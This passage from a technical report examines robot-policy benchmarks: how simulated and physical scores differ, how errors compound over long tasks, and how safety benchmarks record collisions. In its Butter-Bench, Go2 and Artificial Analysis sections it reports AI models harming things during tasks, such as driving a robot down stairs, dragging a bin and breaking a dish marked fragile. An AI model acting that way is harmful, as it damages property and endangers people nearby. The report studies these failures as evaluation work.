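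The recordings show a larger difference between simulated and physical performance than the success rates do. On a task of putting a spoon in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 100% of physical episodes and 80% of simulated ones. On the physical robot, it picked up the spoon on the first try. In the simulated episode that X Square Robot describes, the arm made about ten attempts before it succeeded, and the company saw similar behaviour in nearly every episode. Both episodes count as successes, but repeated attempts on a physical table would give the gripper more chances to knock over nearby objects.

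### When the ranking changes

Zhou and colleagues found much weaker agreement when they compared SIMPLER with physical tests of six policies. They ran each policy for 50 episodes per task in simulation and 50 on physical robots. Two tasks involved a drawer, and two involved moving a plastic eggplant. People ran the physical tests reported below and judged whether each episode succeeded. Each cell gives the physical success rate, then the simulated one, in percent.

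| Policy | Open drawer | Close drawer | Eggplant to basket | Eggplant to sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 80 / 64 | 92 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Open π0 | 48 / 68 | 90 / 48 | 14 / 90 | 94 / 12 |
| Octo | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 0 / 6 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SuSIE | 4 / 0 | 26 / 82 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 0 |
| MiniVLA | 64 / 60 | 98 / 46 | 76 / 20 | 0 / 4 |

The Pearson correlation between simulated and physical scores is 0.94 for opening the drawer, in line with the optimistic studies, but only 0.27 for closing it. SuSIE had the highest simulated success rate at closing the drawer, 82%, but succeeded in only 26% of physical episodes. MiniVLA succeeded in 46% of simulated episodes and 98% of physical ones. Choosing SuSIE over MiniVLA because of its simulated score would have lowered the physical success rate by 72 percentage points.

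The MMRV for closing the drawer shows how the measure works. OpenVLA's worst misordering is with SuSIE, 66 points below it on the physical robot. Open π0's is also with SuSIE, at 64 points. SuSIE and MiniVLA each have a worst misordering of 72 points, with each other, and the remaining two policies have none. The average is

$$\frac{0.66 + 0.64 + 0.72 + 0.72 + 0 + 0}{6} \approx 0.46$$

For moving the eggplant to the basket, the MMRV is 0.22 and the correlation only 0.13.

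The sink task has much better results on these measures, with a correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of zero, but the entire correlation depends on Open π0, the only policy that ever succeeded on the physical robot. Open π0 also had the highest success rate in simulation, though it succeeded in only 12% of simulated episodes, compared with 94% of physical ones.

SIMPLER may not be responsible for all of this. Zhou and colleagues were promoting physical testing as an alternative, and they built the simulated drawer themselves by following SIMPLER's instructions. Their physical sink only resembled the one in SIMPLER's existing scene. A closer copy might have given better results. Still, many laboratories would use SIMPLER in much the same way, so these results are relevant to anyone who builds a new scene and assumes that the original correlation still holds.

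Simulated scores could still help narrow the choice of policies. On all four tasks, the policy that performed best on the robot was among the top three in simulation. Testing only those three on the robot would have found the best policy with half the physical episodes.

### Three simulators, five policies

A larger comparison from June 2026 suggests that how closely simulated results match physical ones depends on the simulator and on what the tester changes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested five VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) on nine table-top tasks, changing the appearance of the scene, the layout, the instruction or the object to handle. It ran 11,800 simulated episodes and 1,115 physical ones.

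| Simulator | Physics engine | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | SAPIEN | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | MuJoCo | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | Isaac Sim | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after light fine-tuning | Isaac Sim | 0.878 | 0.015 |

SIMPLER's averages cover only three of the four kinds of change, because it had no test with unfamiliar objects.

An average can hide large differences in how well one simulator predicts physical results. When instructions were changed, the five policies ranked in the same order in VLA-Arena as on the physical robot, but when appearance was changed, the two rankings were uncorrelated. A developer who had checked VLA-Arena only with reworded instructions might wrongly have trusted it to show which policy handles poor lighting best.

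Simulated scores were better at predicting which model would come first. VLA-Arena and REALM ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, and it came first on the physical robot under three of them. However, a developer who always chose π0.5 would have done just as well without a simulator, so this isn't a demanding test.

Some of the apparent ranking mistakes may come from chance in the physical results, because each policy ran only five physical episodes per task for each kind of change, or 45 across the nine tasks. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error with 45 episodes is about 7 percentage points.

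The study also found that unfamiliar objects reduced performance on the physical robot the most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes had by far the largest effect. An engineer relying on VLA-Arena could therefore spend months on the less important weakness. The study concludes that a simulator ranks policies better when they fail in it for the same reasons as in reality. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the study compared only three simulators.

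To check whether differences between simulators came from using different objects, they also replaced a banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. The success rates changed, but the policies stayed in the same order. This suggests that the choice of object matters less than the simulator, at least for that task.

Light fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations improved the agreement, as the last row of the table shows. A policy trained on real images may do badly in simulation just because the simulated images are unfamiliar, and a little fine-tuning fixes this. Too much fine-tuning reduced the agreement, which the researchers attribute to policies learning fixed movements. This is worrying for LIBERO because developers normally fine-tune on demonstrations of every task in the test.

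Benchmarks that include both simulated and physical tasks could provide more evidence. RoboDojo (2026) is one such benchmark and covers a wide range of tasks, but according to X Square Robot, it doesn't include an explicit analysis of how well the simulated results predict the physical ones.

### When simulation gives the lower score

A policy trained on physical demonstrations can do worse in simulation than in reality, because the simulator is the unfamiliar environment. People often expect the opposite, which is reasonable for a policy trained in a simulator.

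In X Square Robot's tests, the policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of physical episodes and never in simulation. When it failed to place the simulated glasses properly, their legs could fold, and the policy had no experience with folded glasses. On the spoon task it could try again after a mistake, but a failed attempt with the glasses made the next one harder. A small inaccuracy in the simulated contact could therefore make the policy fail every time in simulation at a task it usually completed on the physical robot.

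A developer can't treat a simulated score as a cautious estimate, because the direction of the error can change between similar tasks. In two tasks with the same robot, object and scene, Open π0 did 82 percentage points worse in simulation than on the physical robot when it moved an eggplant to the sink, but 76 points better when it moved the eggplant to the basket. No single correction to the simulated scores would have fixed both errors.

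Low scores can also affect safety indirectly. If a gentle policy fails in simulation but would work on a physical robot, the developer may choose a rougher policy that happens to do better in simulation.

### Direct comparisons with LIBERO and HumanoidBench

None of these studies compares a group of policies' standard LIBERO or HumanoidBench scores with their results on physical robots. VLA-Arena uses the same physics engine as LIBERO, but it has different tasks and scenes, so its correlation of 0.725 is not an estimate for LIBERO.

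Wu and colleagues come closest to testing whether LIBERO scores predict physical results. They rebuilt LIBERO's tasks in Isaac Lab, a different simulator, and added touch sensing. They report that a model fine-tuned only on simulated data succeeded in at least 98% of episodes on similar tasks with a physical arm. This is good evidence that skills learned in simulation can transfer to such tasks when the simulated and physical set-ups match. It doesn't show that a policy that scores 99% on standard LIBERO will do better on a physical robot than one that scores 95%.

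Their work also shows that LIBERO results can depend heavily on the simulator. Recorded movements that succeeded 85% of the time in the original MuJoCo version succeeded 76% of the time in Isaac Lab with the same simulated robot. On the longer tasks, success fell from 86% to 66%. Replacing the gripper with one that had touch sensors reduced overall success to 60%. Since the same movements can give such different results in two simulators, there is little reason to expect a LIBERO score to match the success rate on a physical robot.

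Researchers could test directly whether LIBERO scores predict physical results, but it would take a lot of work. They would have to build its scenes with real objects, match the simulated cameras and robot arm, and run a varied group of policies in both settings. If every policy scored between 98% and 99% in simulation, the scores would be too close together for the comparison to reveal much. Researchers would need to include weaker policies or use harder versions of the tasks, such as those in LIBERO-Plus.

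HumanoidBench scores can't be compared with results on the same physical robot, because the simulated robot has no exact physical counterpart. Researchers could simulate an available humanoid and compare that simulation with the real robot, but the result would apply to the new simulation and not to existing HumanoidBench scores.

### Using a high correlation

The best use of a well-correlated simulator is to choose which policies to test on a physical robot. A developer with twenty versions of a policy might run all of them in simulation and the best five on the robot. The physical tests will probably reveal any policy that scored too high in simulation, so the main risk is that a good policy scored too low and missed the shortlist. The developer should still check that the correlation was measured on policies, tasks and scene changes similar to their own.

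Estimating a failure rate requires more. In the example with five policies, an engineer who knew the physical results could subtract 30 points from each simulated score. A sixth policy with 85% in simulation would then have a predicted physical rate of 55%. But the correction itself comes from physical trials, and it works only if the new policy has the same gap as the others. Open π0's opposite errors on the two eggplant tasks show how badly that assumption can fail. (Statistical methods can combine simulated and physical episodes in one estimate, but they need physical episodes too.)

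The usual correlation studies are much too small to test whether simulation predicts rare failures. Suppose a policy drops a bottle from shoulder height once in 1,000 episodes on average. The chance of seeing no such drop in 50 physical episodes is 0.999^50, or about 95%. If none of the policies drops a bottle this way in the physical tests, researchers have nothing to correlate with the simulated drops. They could run a million simulated episodes to estimate the drop rate precisely, but the estimate would be useful only if real bottles slip under the same conditions as simulated ones.

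A policy's success rate also doesn't determine how hard it grips. Wu and colleagues measured grip forces for four of their policies on three tasks. On average, the policies gripped harder when instructed to grip firmly than when instructed to grip gently, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The amount of force differed between simulation and the physical robot, and from object to object.

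This matters when an object can break. Suppose a paper cup collapses at 8 newtons, and a policy told to be gentle presses with 5 newtons in simulation and 9 on the robot. Its grip could still be weaker than when it is told to be firm, in both settings, but the physical robot would crush the cup. The physical measurements also have errors. Wu and colleagues found that individual fingertip readings were inaccurate during contact, so they used the sum of the two as an approximation.

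Even a perfect prediction of the physical success rate can leave out damaging contact. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of their automated physical episodes and found that the arm had often hit the scene hard enough to make a motor fail. Their system restarted the motor, ran the episode again and left the interrupted attempt out of the score.

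## How do small errors in each turn add up over a task?

A robot that gets 99% of its turns right would finish only about 37% of its 100-turn tasks if any error ended the task. Real robots can do much better, because they correct many of their mistakes, or worse, because one mistake can lead to more. For safety, it matters most whether the robot can undo an error. An arm can try again after a missed grasp but not after breaking a glass, and benchmarks that allow retries until time runs out tend to hide the difference between these two kinds of error.

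### When errors are independent

Suppose each turn goes right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and a task needs n correct turns in a row. The chance of success is then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{\,n}$$

If a robot has a 99% chance of getting each turn right and any error fails the task, it completes a 100-turn task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per turn, it completes about 90% of 100-turn tasks, but only about 37% of tasks that take 1,000 turns, the limit for some HumanoidBench episodes. To complete 99% of 100-turn tasks, it could make only about one error in 10,000 turns. The best policies score about 99% on LIBERO, though they probably make errors more often than that, because most errors are small and the next camera image gives the policy a chance to correct them.

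Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimate too pessimistic, because the policy can sometimes correct an error on a later turn. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of a bottle, for example, the policy can close the gap on the next turn, and the task takes only a little longer.

The estimate can also be too optimistic. If the gripper knocks the bottle over, the next image shows a bottle on its side, which may not appear in any demonstration. The chance of a correct turn may then be far below 99%, and the next wrong movement can take the robot even further from anything it has practised. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

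### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad compounding can get. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert encounters. The task lasts T turns, and each turn has a cost between 0 and 1. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

where J is now the expected total cost of the task, π is the policy and π* is the expert.

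One factor of T comes from the number of turns on which the policy could make its first mistake. The other comes from the turns after that mistake, all of which the policy gets wrong in the worst case. This can happen because the mistake may put the robot in situations that the expert never encountered, where ε doesn't describe how the policy behaves.

For example, suppose ε is 0.001, T is 100, and each turn the robot spends off course has a cost of 1. The bound then allows 10 extra turns off course. If the robot never recovers from its first mistake, it spends about 4.9 turns off course on average. For a task of 200 turns, the average is about 19, nearly four times as much, because doubling the task's length roughly doubles both the chance of going off course (from about 10% to 18%) and the time the robot then spends there.

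The bound is a worst case, not a forecast for any particular robot. With ε at 0.01 and T at 100, it allows an extra cost of 100, which is uninformative because 100 turns can't cost more than that anyway. But no generally tighter bound is possible for this kind of training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that on some problems the cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

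### Training on the robot's own mistakes

The same paper introduces a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A policy first trains on ordinary demonstrations. The robot then runs the policy and records the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes. For each situation, the expert provides the movement they would have made. Engineers add these examples to the training data, train a new policy and repeat. If the policy tends to knock bottles over, the data will soon include correct responses to a bottle on its side.

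If a policy has an error rate of ε in the situations that it gets into itself, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong movement can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose again that ε is 0.001 and T is 100. If the expert can always recover at a cost of at most 5, then u is 5 and the extra cost is at most 0.5. If one wrong movement can ruin the whole task, then u is 100 and the extra cost can reach 10, the same as without corrective data.

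The linear growth therefore depends on the robot being able to recover from its errors. Training with DAgger could still lower ε by making an arm drop fewer glasses, but demonstrations can't teach the arm to repair a glass once it has broken.

Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger assumes unlimited runs in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly with u times T, and a training loss that is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks generally don't meet the last condition. The guarantee covers only the best policy from all the rounds, and its bound includes an additional constant.

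Two of the paper's tests used video games, a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no damage. On a physical robot, the early rounds would require letting a poor policy make mistakes so that an expert can correct them. Having the expert keep control part of the time in those rounds should reduce the danger.

### When movements are continuous

Counting mistakes makes sense when a policy chooses between a few options, such as left and right. For a gripper that can move any distance, researchers have to measure how far the policy's movement is from the expert's instead. Otherwise almost every turn would count as a mistake, since moving the gripper 20.1 millimetres when the expert moved it 20 would be a disagreement.

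*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small differences between a learner and the expert it imitates can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even under conditions that seem favourable. The expert always responds to the same situation in the same way, and to similar situations in similar ways. The system is also stable, so the effects of a small push die away quickly, whether the expert is controlling it or nothing is. The learner sees only demonstrations and doesn't know how the system responds to commands.

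For some problems that meet these conditions, every policy as smooth and predictable as the expert's has an exponentially larger error in use than is achievable on the demonstrations, regardless of the training algorithm.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Whichever policy the learner chooses, its corrections make errors grow in one of the systems.

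A simple formula shows how much depends on whether errors shrink or grow. Let each turn multiply the existing position error by a and add a new error of 0.1 millimetres:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + 0.1$$

| Effect of each turn on the existing error | Error after 50 turns | Error after 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 5% (a = 0.95) | 1.8 mm | 2.0 mm |
| Stays the same (a = 1) | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Grows by 5% (a = 1.05) | 21 mm | 261 mm |

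The policy is equally accurate on each turn in all three cases, so its error on the demonstrations wouldn't reveal which case applies. (The values of a are made up, and the theorem doesn't supply one for any real robot.)

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved a harsher result for unstable systems, in which small disturbances grow by themselves. No method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth on every such problem. A standing humanoid is unstable in this sense because it falls without constant correction. This is one reason to train its balance by trial and error instead.

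They also prove that ordinary imitation compounds errors only to a limited extent if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough. The theorems describe what can happen rather than what usually does, so they don't imply that most robot arms drift off course. They do support collecting varied demonstrations, including some that start from slightly wrong positions.

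### Committing to several movements at once

Errors can also build up less when each turn covers several movements, as it does for most VLAs. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this in a simulation of one of their difficult systems. Errors grew quickly with an ordinary imitation policy and less with a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random numbers. Carrying out four or eight movements at a time reduced the errors further.

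Sending no commands, or random ones, eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. The system was stable when left alone, so the policies' corrections were making the errors grow. Correcting less often helped.

Fewer turns also mean fewer chances to make a wrong decision. If each turn succeeds 99% of the time, a robot making one movement per turn has a 37% chance of completing a task of 100 movements. With eight movements per turn, the task takes 13 turns and the chance rises to 88%. The real gain is smaller because eight movements are harder to predict than one. If a run of eight goes wrong as often as eight separate movements would, the robot gains nothing from taking fewer turns.

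The disadvantage is that the robot can't react to anything new until the run ends. If each movement takes a tenth of a second, a run of eight takes 0.8 seconds. A glass knocked off a 90-centimetre counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so it could break before the policy uses another image.

Very long runs fail for the same reason. In *Claude plays robotics* (Anthropic, 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues asked language models to plan a simulated four-legged robot's entire route from a map, with no camera. Practice helped on a simple L-shaped corridor, but neither of two Claude models completed a single trial on a longer course, even after 20 practice runs.

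Sending a moderate number of commands at once can help language models control physical robots, however. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test by the company Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls. With controls that let it send several commands at once and adjust the speed, it succeeded in all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The test doesn't separate the effect of sending several commands at once from that of adjusting the speed.

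### Errors a robot can and can't undo

A missed grasp usually leaves the bottle where it was, so the robot can try again. The robot can't recover from breaking a glass or damaging itself in a fall without someone to clean up or make repairs. Many errors fall in between. If a bottle tips over, the robot can pick it up as long as it hasn't broken or rolled off the table.

Suppose a robot arm has time for three tries at moving a glass onto a shelf. On each try, it succeeds 80% of the time, misses the glass harmlessly 15% of the time and drops it 5% of the time. In a simulator where glasses don't break and a dropped glass stays within reach, the arm can try again after either kind of error. A physical arm can try again only after a miss, because every dropped glass breaks.

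| Result after up to three tries | Simulated glass | Real glass |
|---|---|---|
| On the shelf | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| Broken | 0% | 5.9% |
| Time ran out | 0.8% | 0.3% |

In this example, the arm performs equally well on every try, and the simulator predicts its misses and drops perfectly. The benchmark would still report a 99.2% success rate for an arm that breaks nearly six glasses in every 100. Simulating how glasses shatter would fix this, but so would ending the episode when the arm drops one. Recording the first-try success rate would also help, though it wouldn't show which failures were drops.

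Retries can also account for much of the difference between older and newer models. Berman and colleagues gave language models simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with flippers. First attempts were about equally good across most model generations, and the newer models pulled ahead mainly on later attempts. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception, with better first attempts on the pendulum. The other newer models would have had little advantage on a task where the first failure breaks something.

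Some physical robots can already recover from harmless errors. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech in which GPT-6 Astra directs a Unitree G1 humanoid. When the hand misses an object, the robot tries another grip or moves to a new position. If that fails, it reports the problem to Astra, which makes a new plan. The team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so it isn't yet clear how often the recovery works.

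Overheating also limits how long a physical robot can keep trying. HomeBody's finger motors overheat in long use, and an overheated arm ended 25 of the 300 physical trials covered in Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

A warning doesn't always prevent an irrecoverable error. In a simulated test by the company Artificial Analysis, nine language models directed a humanoid robot that had to handle a dish. According to Laurente-Ticong, seven of the models broke the dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

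### From one episode to a working day

A HumanoidBench episode lasts at most 20 seconds, but a robot at work may run for hours. Suppose a humanoid has a 0.1% chance of falling in each 20-second stretch. An eight-hour shift contains 1,440 such stretches, so the expected number of falls is

$$1{,}440 \times 0.001 = 1.44$$

A robot that stays up in 99.9% of its episodes would therefore fall an average of 1.44 times per shift. If the falls are independent, the chance of at least one in a shift is about 76%. If they come in clusters, for example because a joint has overheated, the average stays the same, but more shifts would pass without a fall and the rest would have more falls each. For the chance of any fall in a shift to be 1%, the robot could fall in only about one of every 143,000 episodes, and confirming such a low rate would take a very large number of trials.

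The same calculation applies to handling objects. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that a humanoid at a BMW plant moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. At that pace, a robot that dropped one part in 1,000 would drop one about every 14 hours.

### Butter-Bench: a language model gives the commands

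Errors also build up when a language model directs a robot through ready-made commands. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a physical TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms. On each turn, the model chooses one action, such as driving a certain distance, turning, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message. Existing software handles the steering, so the test mainly measures the model's decisions.

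Six models each attempted six tasks related to delivering butter in a home or office, with five runs per task. For comparison, three people controlled the robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 63 | 100 |
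| Work out which package has the butter | 80 | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 10 | 67 |
| Plan a route in stages of at most 4 metres | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40 | 27 | 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall average, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Five runs are too few for a precise score on any one task, since two successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. The overall gap is much more reliable because it comes from 30 runs per model.

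In some failures, errors build up from turn to turn. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter and turned the robot for a better look. It overshot, overshot again when turning back, lost sight of the packages and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues point out that this counts as a failure even though checking when unsure is usually good behaviour.

Early errors also hid later ones. Butter-Bench began as a single long delivery with the 4-metre limit, but the models got stuck on navigation so consistently that the researchers couldn't test the later steps. They then split the delivery into separate tasks and removed the limit from the full delivery.

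In the final version, four models completed the whole delivery in two of five runs, although multiplying their scores on the separate tasks would give zero. This is probably because the whole delivery was easier in places. It had no 4-metre limit, and the robot could pass without noticing that the user had moved.

Repeated attempts could produce a success by accident. On the route-planning task, the models tended to pick points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls. After several failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted round the corner and got close enough to finish. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% on this task to luck.

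The most serious errors reported from the benchmark's tests don't appear in its scores. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, wrote that its robot "keeps driving off the stairs" when asked to clean the office. During testing, models drove the robot down stairs until the instructions told them that it had wheels. They also had trouble telling stairs from ramps. When a model moved closer to photograph the stairs and warn people about them, its imprecise movements took the robot over the edge. A robot can recover from moving a few centimetres too far in the middle of a room, but the same error at the top of a staircase can make it fall.

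### Tests with newer models

Berman and colleagues ran newer models on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They report individual cases because they could do only a few runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small rubbish bin, wrongly classed it as out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught on the bin and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. In another, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and steered the robot towards the door until someone intervened.

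No model guided the robot through a full lap of the office corridors. Models missed openings, or acted as if the robot had entered a corridor when it hadn't, and then chose the next turn from the wrong position. In simulation, giving the model the robot's heading improved the overall navigation score for every model and setting tested, as we would expect if errors in direction were accumulating. A robot that walks 10 metres at 10 degrees off course ends up about 1.7 metres to one side, but a compass reading lets it correct its direction before it drifts that far.

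A language model can also add errors to a system that already works. Berman and colleagues had models supervise a VLA on LIBERO's tasks and let them change its movements. The VLA did worse with every model than it did alone, partly because the models overrode good decisions. But on three new tasks that the VLA never completed alone, some of the stronger models succeeded a few times.

Long pauses between commands leave even more time for the robot's surroundings to change. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra has to stop for seconds at a time before its next movement. In three seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 4 metres, so the image used to choose the command may no longer show who is near the robot.

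Newer models are better at single steps but aren't yet reliable over whole jobs. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports on Robots' Last Exam, a simulated benchmark from November 2026 based on work in places such as cafés and warehouses. The best model completed 46 of 80 separate tasks, each starting from a prepared position. Nine models tried 16 whole jobs with a simulated two-armed robot, and none completed any of them.

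That is roughly what we would expect if errors were independent. With a success rate of 46 out of 80 on each step, the chance of completing five steps in a row is about 6%, or one job in 16. The comparison is loose because the separate tasks may have used an easier way of controlling the robot. With free-floating grippers in place of a robot body, the best model finished 5 of the 16 jobs.

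## Do benchmark scores record unsafe behaviour?

Most benchmark scores do not record unsafe behaviour. A LIBERO score depends only on whether the robot met the task's goal, and HumanoidBench penalises collisions in only three tasks. Several newer benchmarks do record collisions, excessive force or dangerous decisions, and their results are much worse than ordinary success rates suggest. In one of them, a leading policy completed 58% of its tasks but avoided collisions in only 17% of its episodes. These benchmarks also run mostly in simulation, so they are better at exposing unsafe policies than at showing that a policy is safe.

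### Two policies with the same success rate

LIBERO's goal check does not detect a glass knocked over on the way to the basket, though the glass would still be lying there at the end. If the arm swept past someone's face, the final state would contain no trace of it, because the arm would have moved away and nothing would have fallen over.

Some hazards also disappear before the check at the end of an episode. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. The episode passes because it ends with the apple on a clean plate, even though the apple touched the stains.

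Suppose two policies each succeed in 95% of episodes, but policy A hits something it shouldn't in 1% of episodes and policy B in 20%. They get the same score on a benchmark that checks only the final state. At a thousand bottles a day, policy A would hit something while handling about 10 of them, and policy B while handling about 200.

These figures don't quite determine how often each policy succeeds cleanly, because some collisions may happen in episodes that fail anyway. If S is the success rate and C the share of episodes with a collision, the rate of clean successes, Q, must lie in the range

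$$\max(0,\ S - C) \le Q \le \min(S,\ 1 - C)$$

For policy A that means 94% to 95%, and for policy B 75% to 80%.

Recording collisions would take very little extra work, since a physics engine already computes which bodies touch at every step. Fifty episodes would normally be enough to tell these two policies apart, because policy A would usually collide in at most one and policy B in about ten.

### Measures that record harm

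The *collision rate* is the share of episodes with at least one forbidden contact. The benchmark's designers have to list which contacts are forbidden, because a gripper must touch an object to lift it. The rate counts a brush against a curtain the same as a blow to someone's hand, and it leaves out near misses.

*Contact force* measures how hard the robot pressed or struck something. A benchmark can record the highest force in each episode and count a violation if that force exceeds a limit, such as the force that would crack a glass.

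*Constraint cost* adds up the violations over an episode:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here the cost c is 0 on a turn when the robot breaks no rule and positive when it breaks one. If c is 1 on every turn with a violation, leaning on a glass for ten turns adds as much to the total as ten taps lasting one turn each. Engineers can also use this measure in training, by looking for the policy with the highest return among those whose cost stays below a limit.

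*Safe success* is the share of episodes that reach the goal without any violation. It is probably the most useful single number, but it should be reported with a collision rate, because an arm that stops harmlessly short of the goal gets the same score as one that smashes a glass.

All of these measure *physical safety*, which means not hitting, crushing or dropping things. *Semantic safety* means recognising that an action is dangerous because of what the objects are, such as pouring bleach into food. A common measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of dangerous instructions that a model declines. A robot can have one kind of safety without the other. It could pour bleach into a soup without a collision, or refuse to pour it but break a glass while putting the bleach away.

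### SafeLIBERO: obstacles in the arm's way

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeLIBERO because objects rarely get in the arm's way in the original LIBERO. It takes 16 LIBERO tasks and adds everyday objects as obstacles, either close to the target or directly in the arm's path. A full test runs each of the 32 resulting scenarios 50 times, for 1,600 episodes. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the benchmark measures both ordinary success and freedom from collisions. The table gives both in percent.

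| Policy | Task success | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.2 | 11.3 |
| π0.5 | 57.8 | 17.1 |
| π0.5 with a safety filter | 67.5 | 68.9 |

(The 11.3% for OpenVLA-OFT is the average of its results on the four suites. The paper prints 5.7%, which doesn't match them.)

By the same reasoning as for policies A and B, π0.5 must have completed the task and hit something in at least 57.8 − 17.1 = 40.7% of episodes, so at least 70% of its successes included a collision.

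Standard LIBERO usually puts little in the robot's way, so this result doesn't mean that a policy scoring 97% there hits things in most episodes. The version of π0.5 in this test had also trained on LIBERO's demonstrations, which gave it few examples of going round an obstacle, and the result is partly due to that gap in its training. But an engineer who had only the standard score would have had no warning of it.

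The safety filter, called AEGIS, adjusts the policy's movements before the arm carries them out. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and other software locates that object and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter puts a second ellipsoid around the gripper. It then chooses the movement closest to the policy's own that satisfies

$$\dot{h} \ge -10\,h$$

where h is the distance between the two ellipsoids. With 5 centimetres left, the gripper may approach at up to 50 centimetres per second, and with 1 centimetre left at up to 10. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so in theory the gripper never makes contact.

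With the filter, 31% of episodes still included a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to perception errors, such as when the model named the wrong object or the software underestimated an object's size. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

The filter raised task success on three of the four suites, apparently because without it, π0.5 often knocked obstacles into places where they hid the target. But on the Long suite, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. This may be because after swerving, the arm can end up in positions the policy wasn't trained on, a problem Hu and colleagues observed more generally.

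*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes a newer method that also uses SafeLIBERO but reads the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator. This is a fair way to study control separately from perception, but a physical robot would first have to find the obstacles, which is the step where AEGIS most often went wrong.

### LIBERO-Safety: clutter, hands and moving obstacles

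Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, cover a wider range of hazards. (They are a different group from the one that built EgoGym.) Their benchmark has 75 tasks in five suites, with three levels of difficulty in each:

- In the grasping suite, the arm must take hold of an object by a part that is safe to grip.
- In the interaction suite, it works alongside a simulated person.
- In the table-top suite, it must avoid obstacles, some of which move.
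- In the hand suite, it must avoid a simulated human hand holding an object in mid-air.
- In the reasoning suite, a model must recognise dangerous instructions.

At the hardest level, the tasks include things that the benchmark's training data leaves out, such as unfamiliar obstacles and hand positions.

The training data consists of 19,664 demonstrations without collisions. For each task, a person marks a few key positions, such as where to grasp the object and where to put it down, and a motion planner computes paths between them that avoid every obstacle. Cui and colleagues generated 500 candidates for each of 40 tasks, which people then screened. Marking the positions took a person 1.8 minutes per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the arm by hand.

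If the robot touches a forbidden object or presses too hard on a delicate one, the episode ends and counts as a failure. The benchmark's success rate therefore includes only safe successes. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned eight VLAs on the demonstrations and ran each task ten times with each of three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of safe successes, averaged over the three levels.

| Policy | Grasping | Interaction | Table-top | Hand |
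|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 6 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
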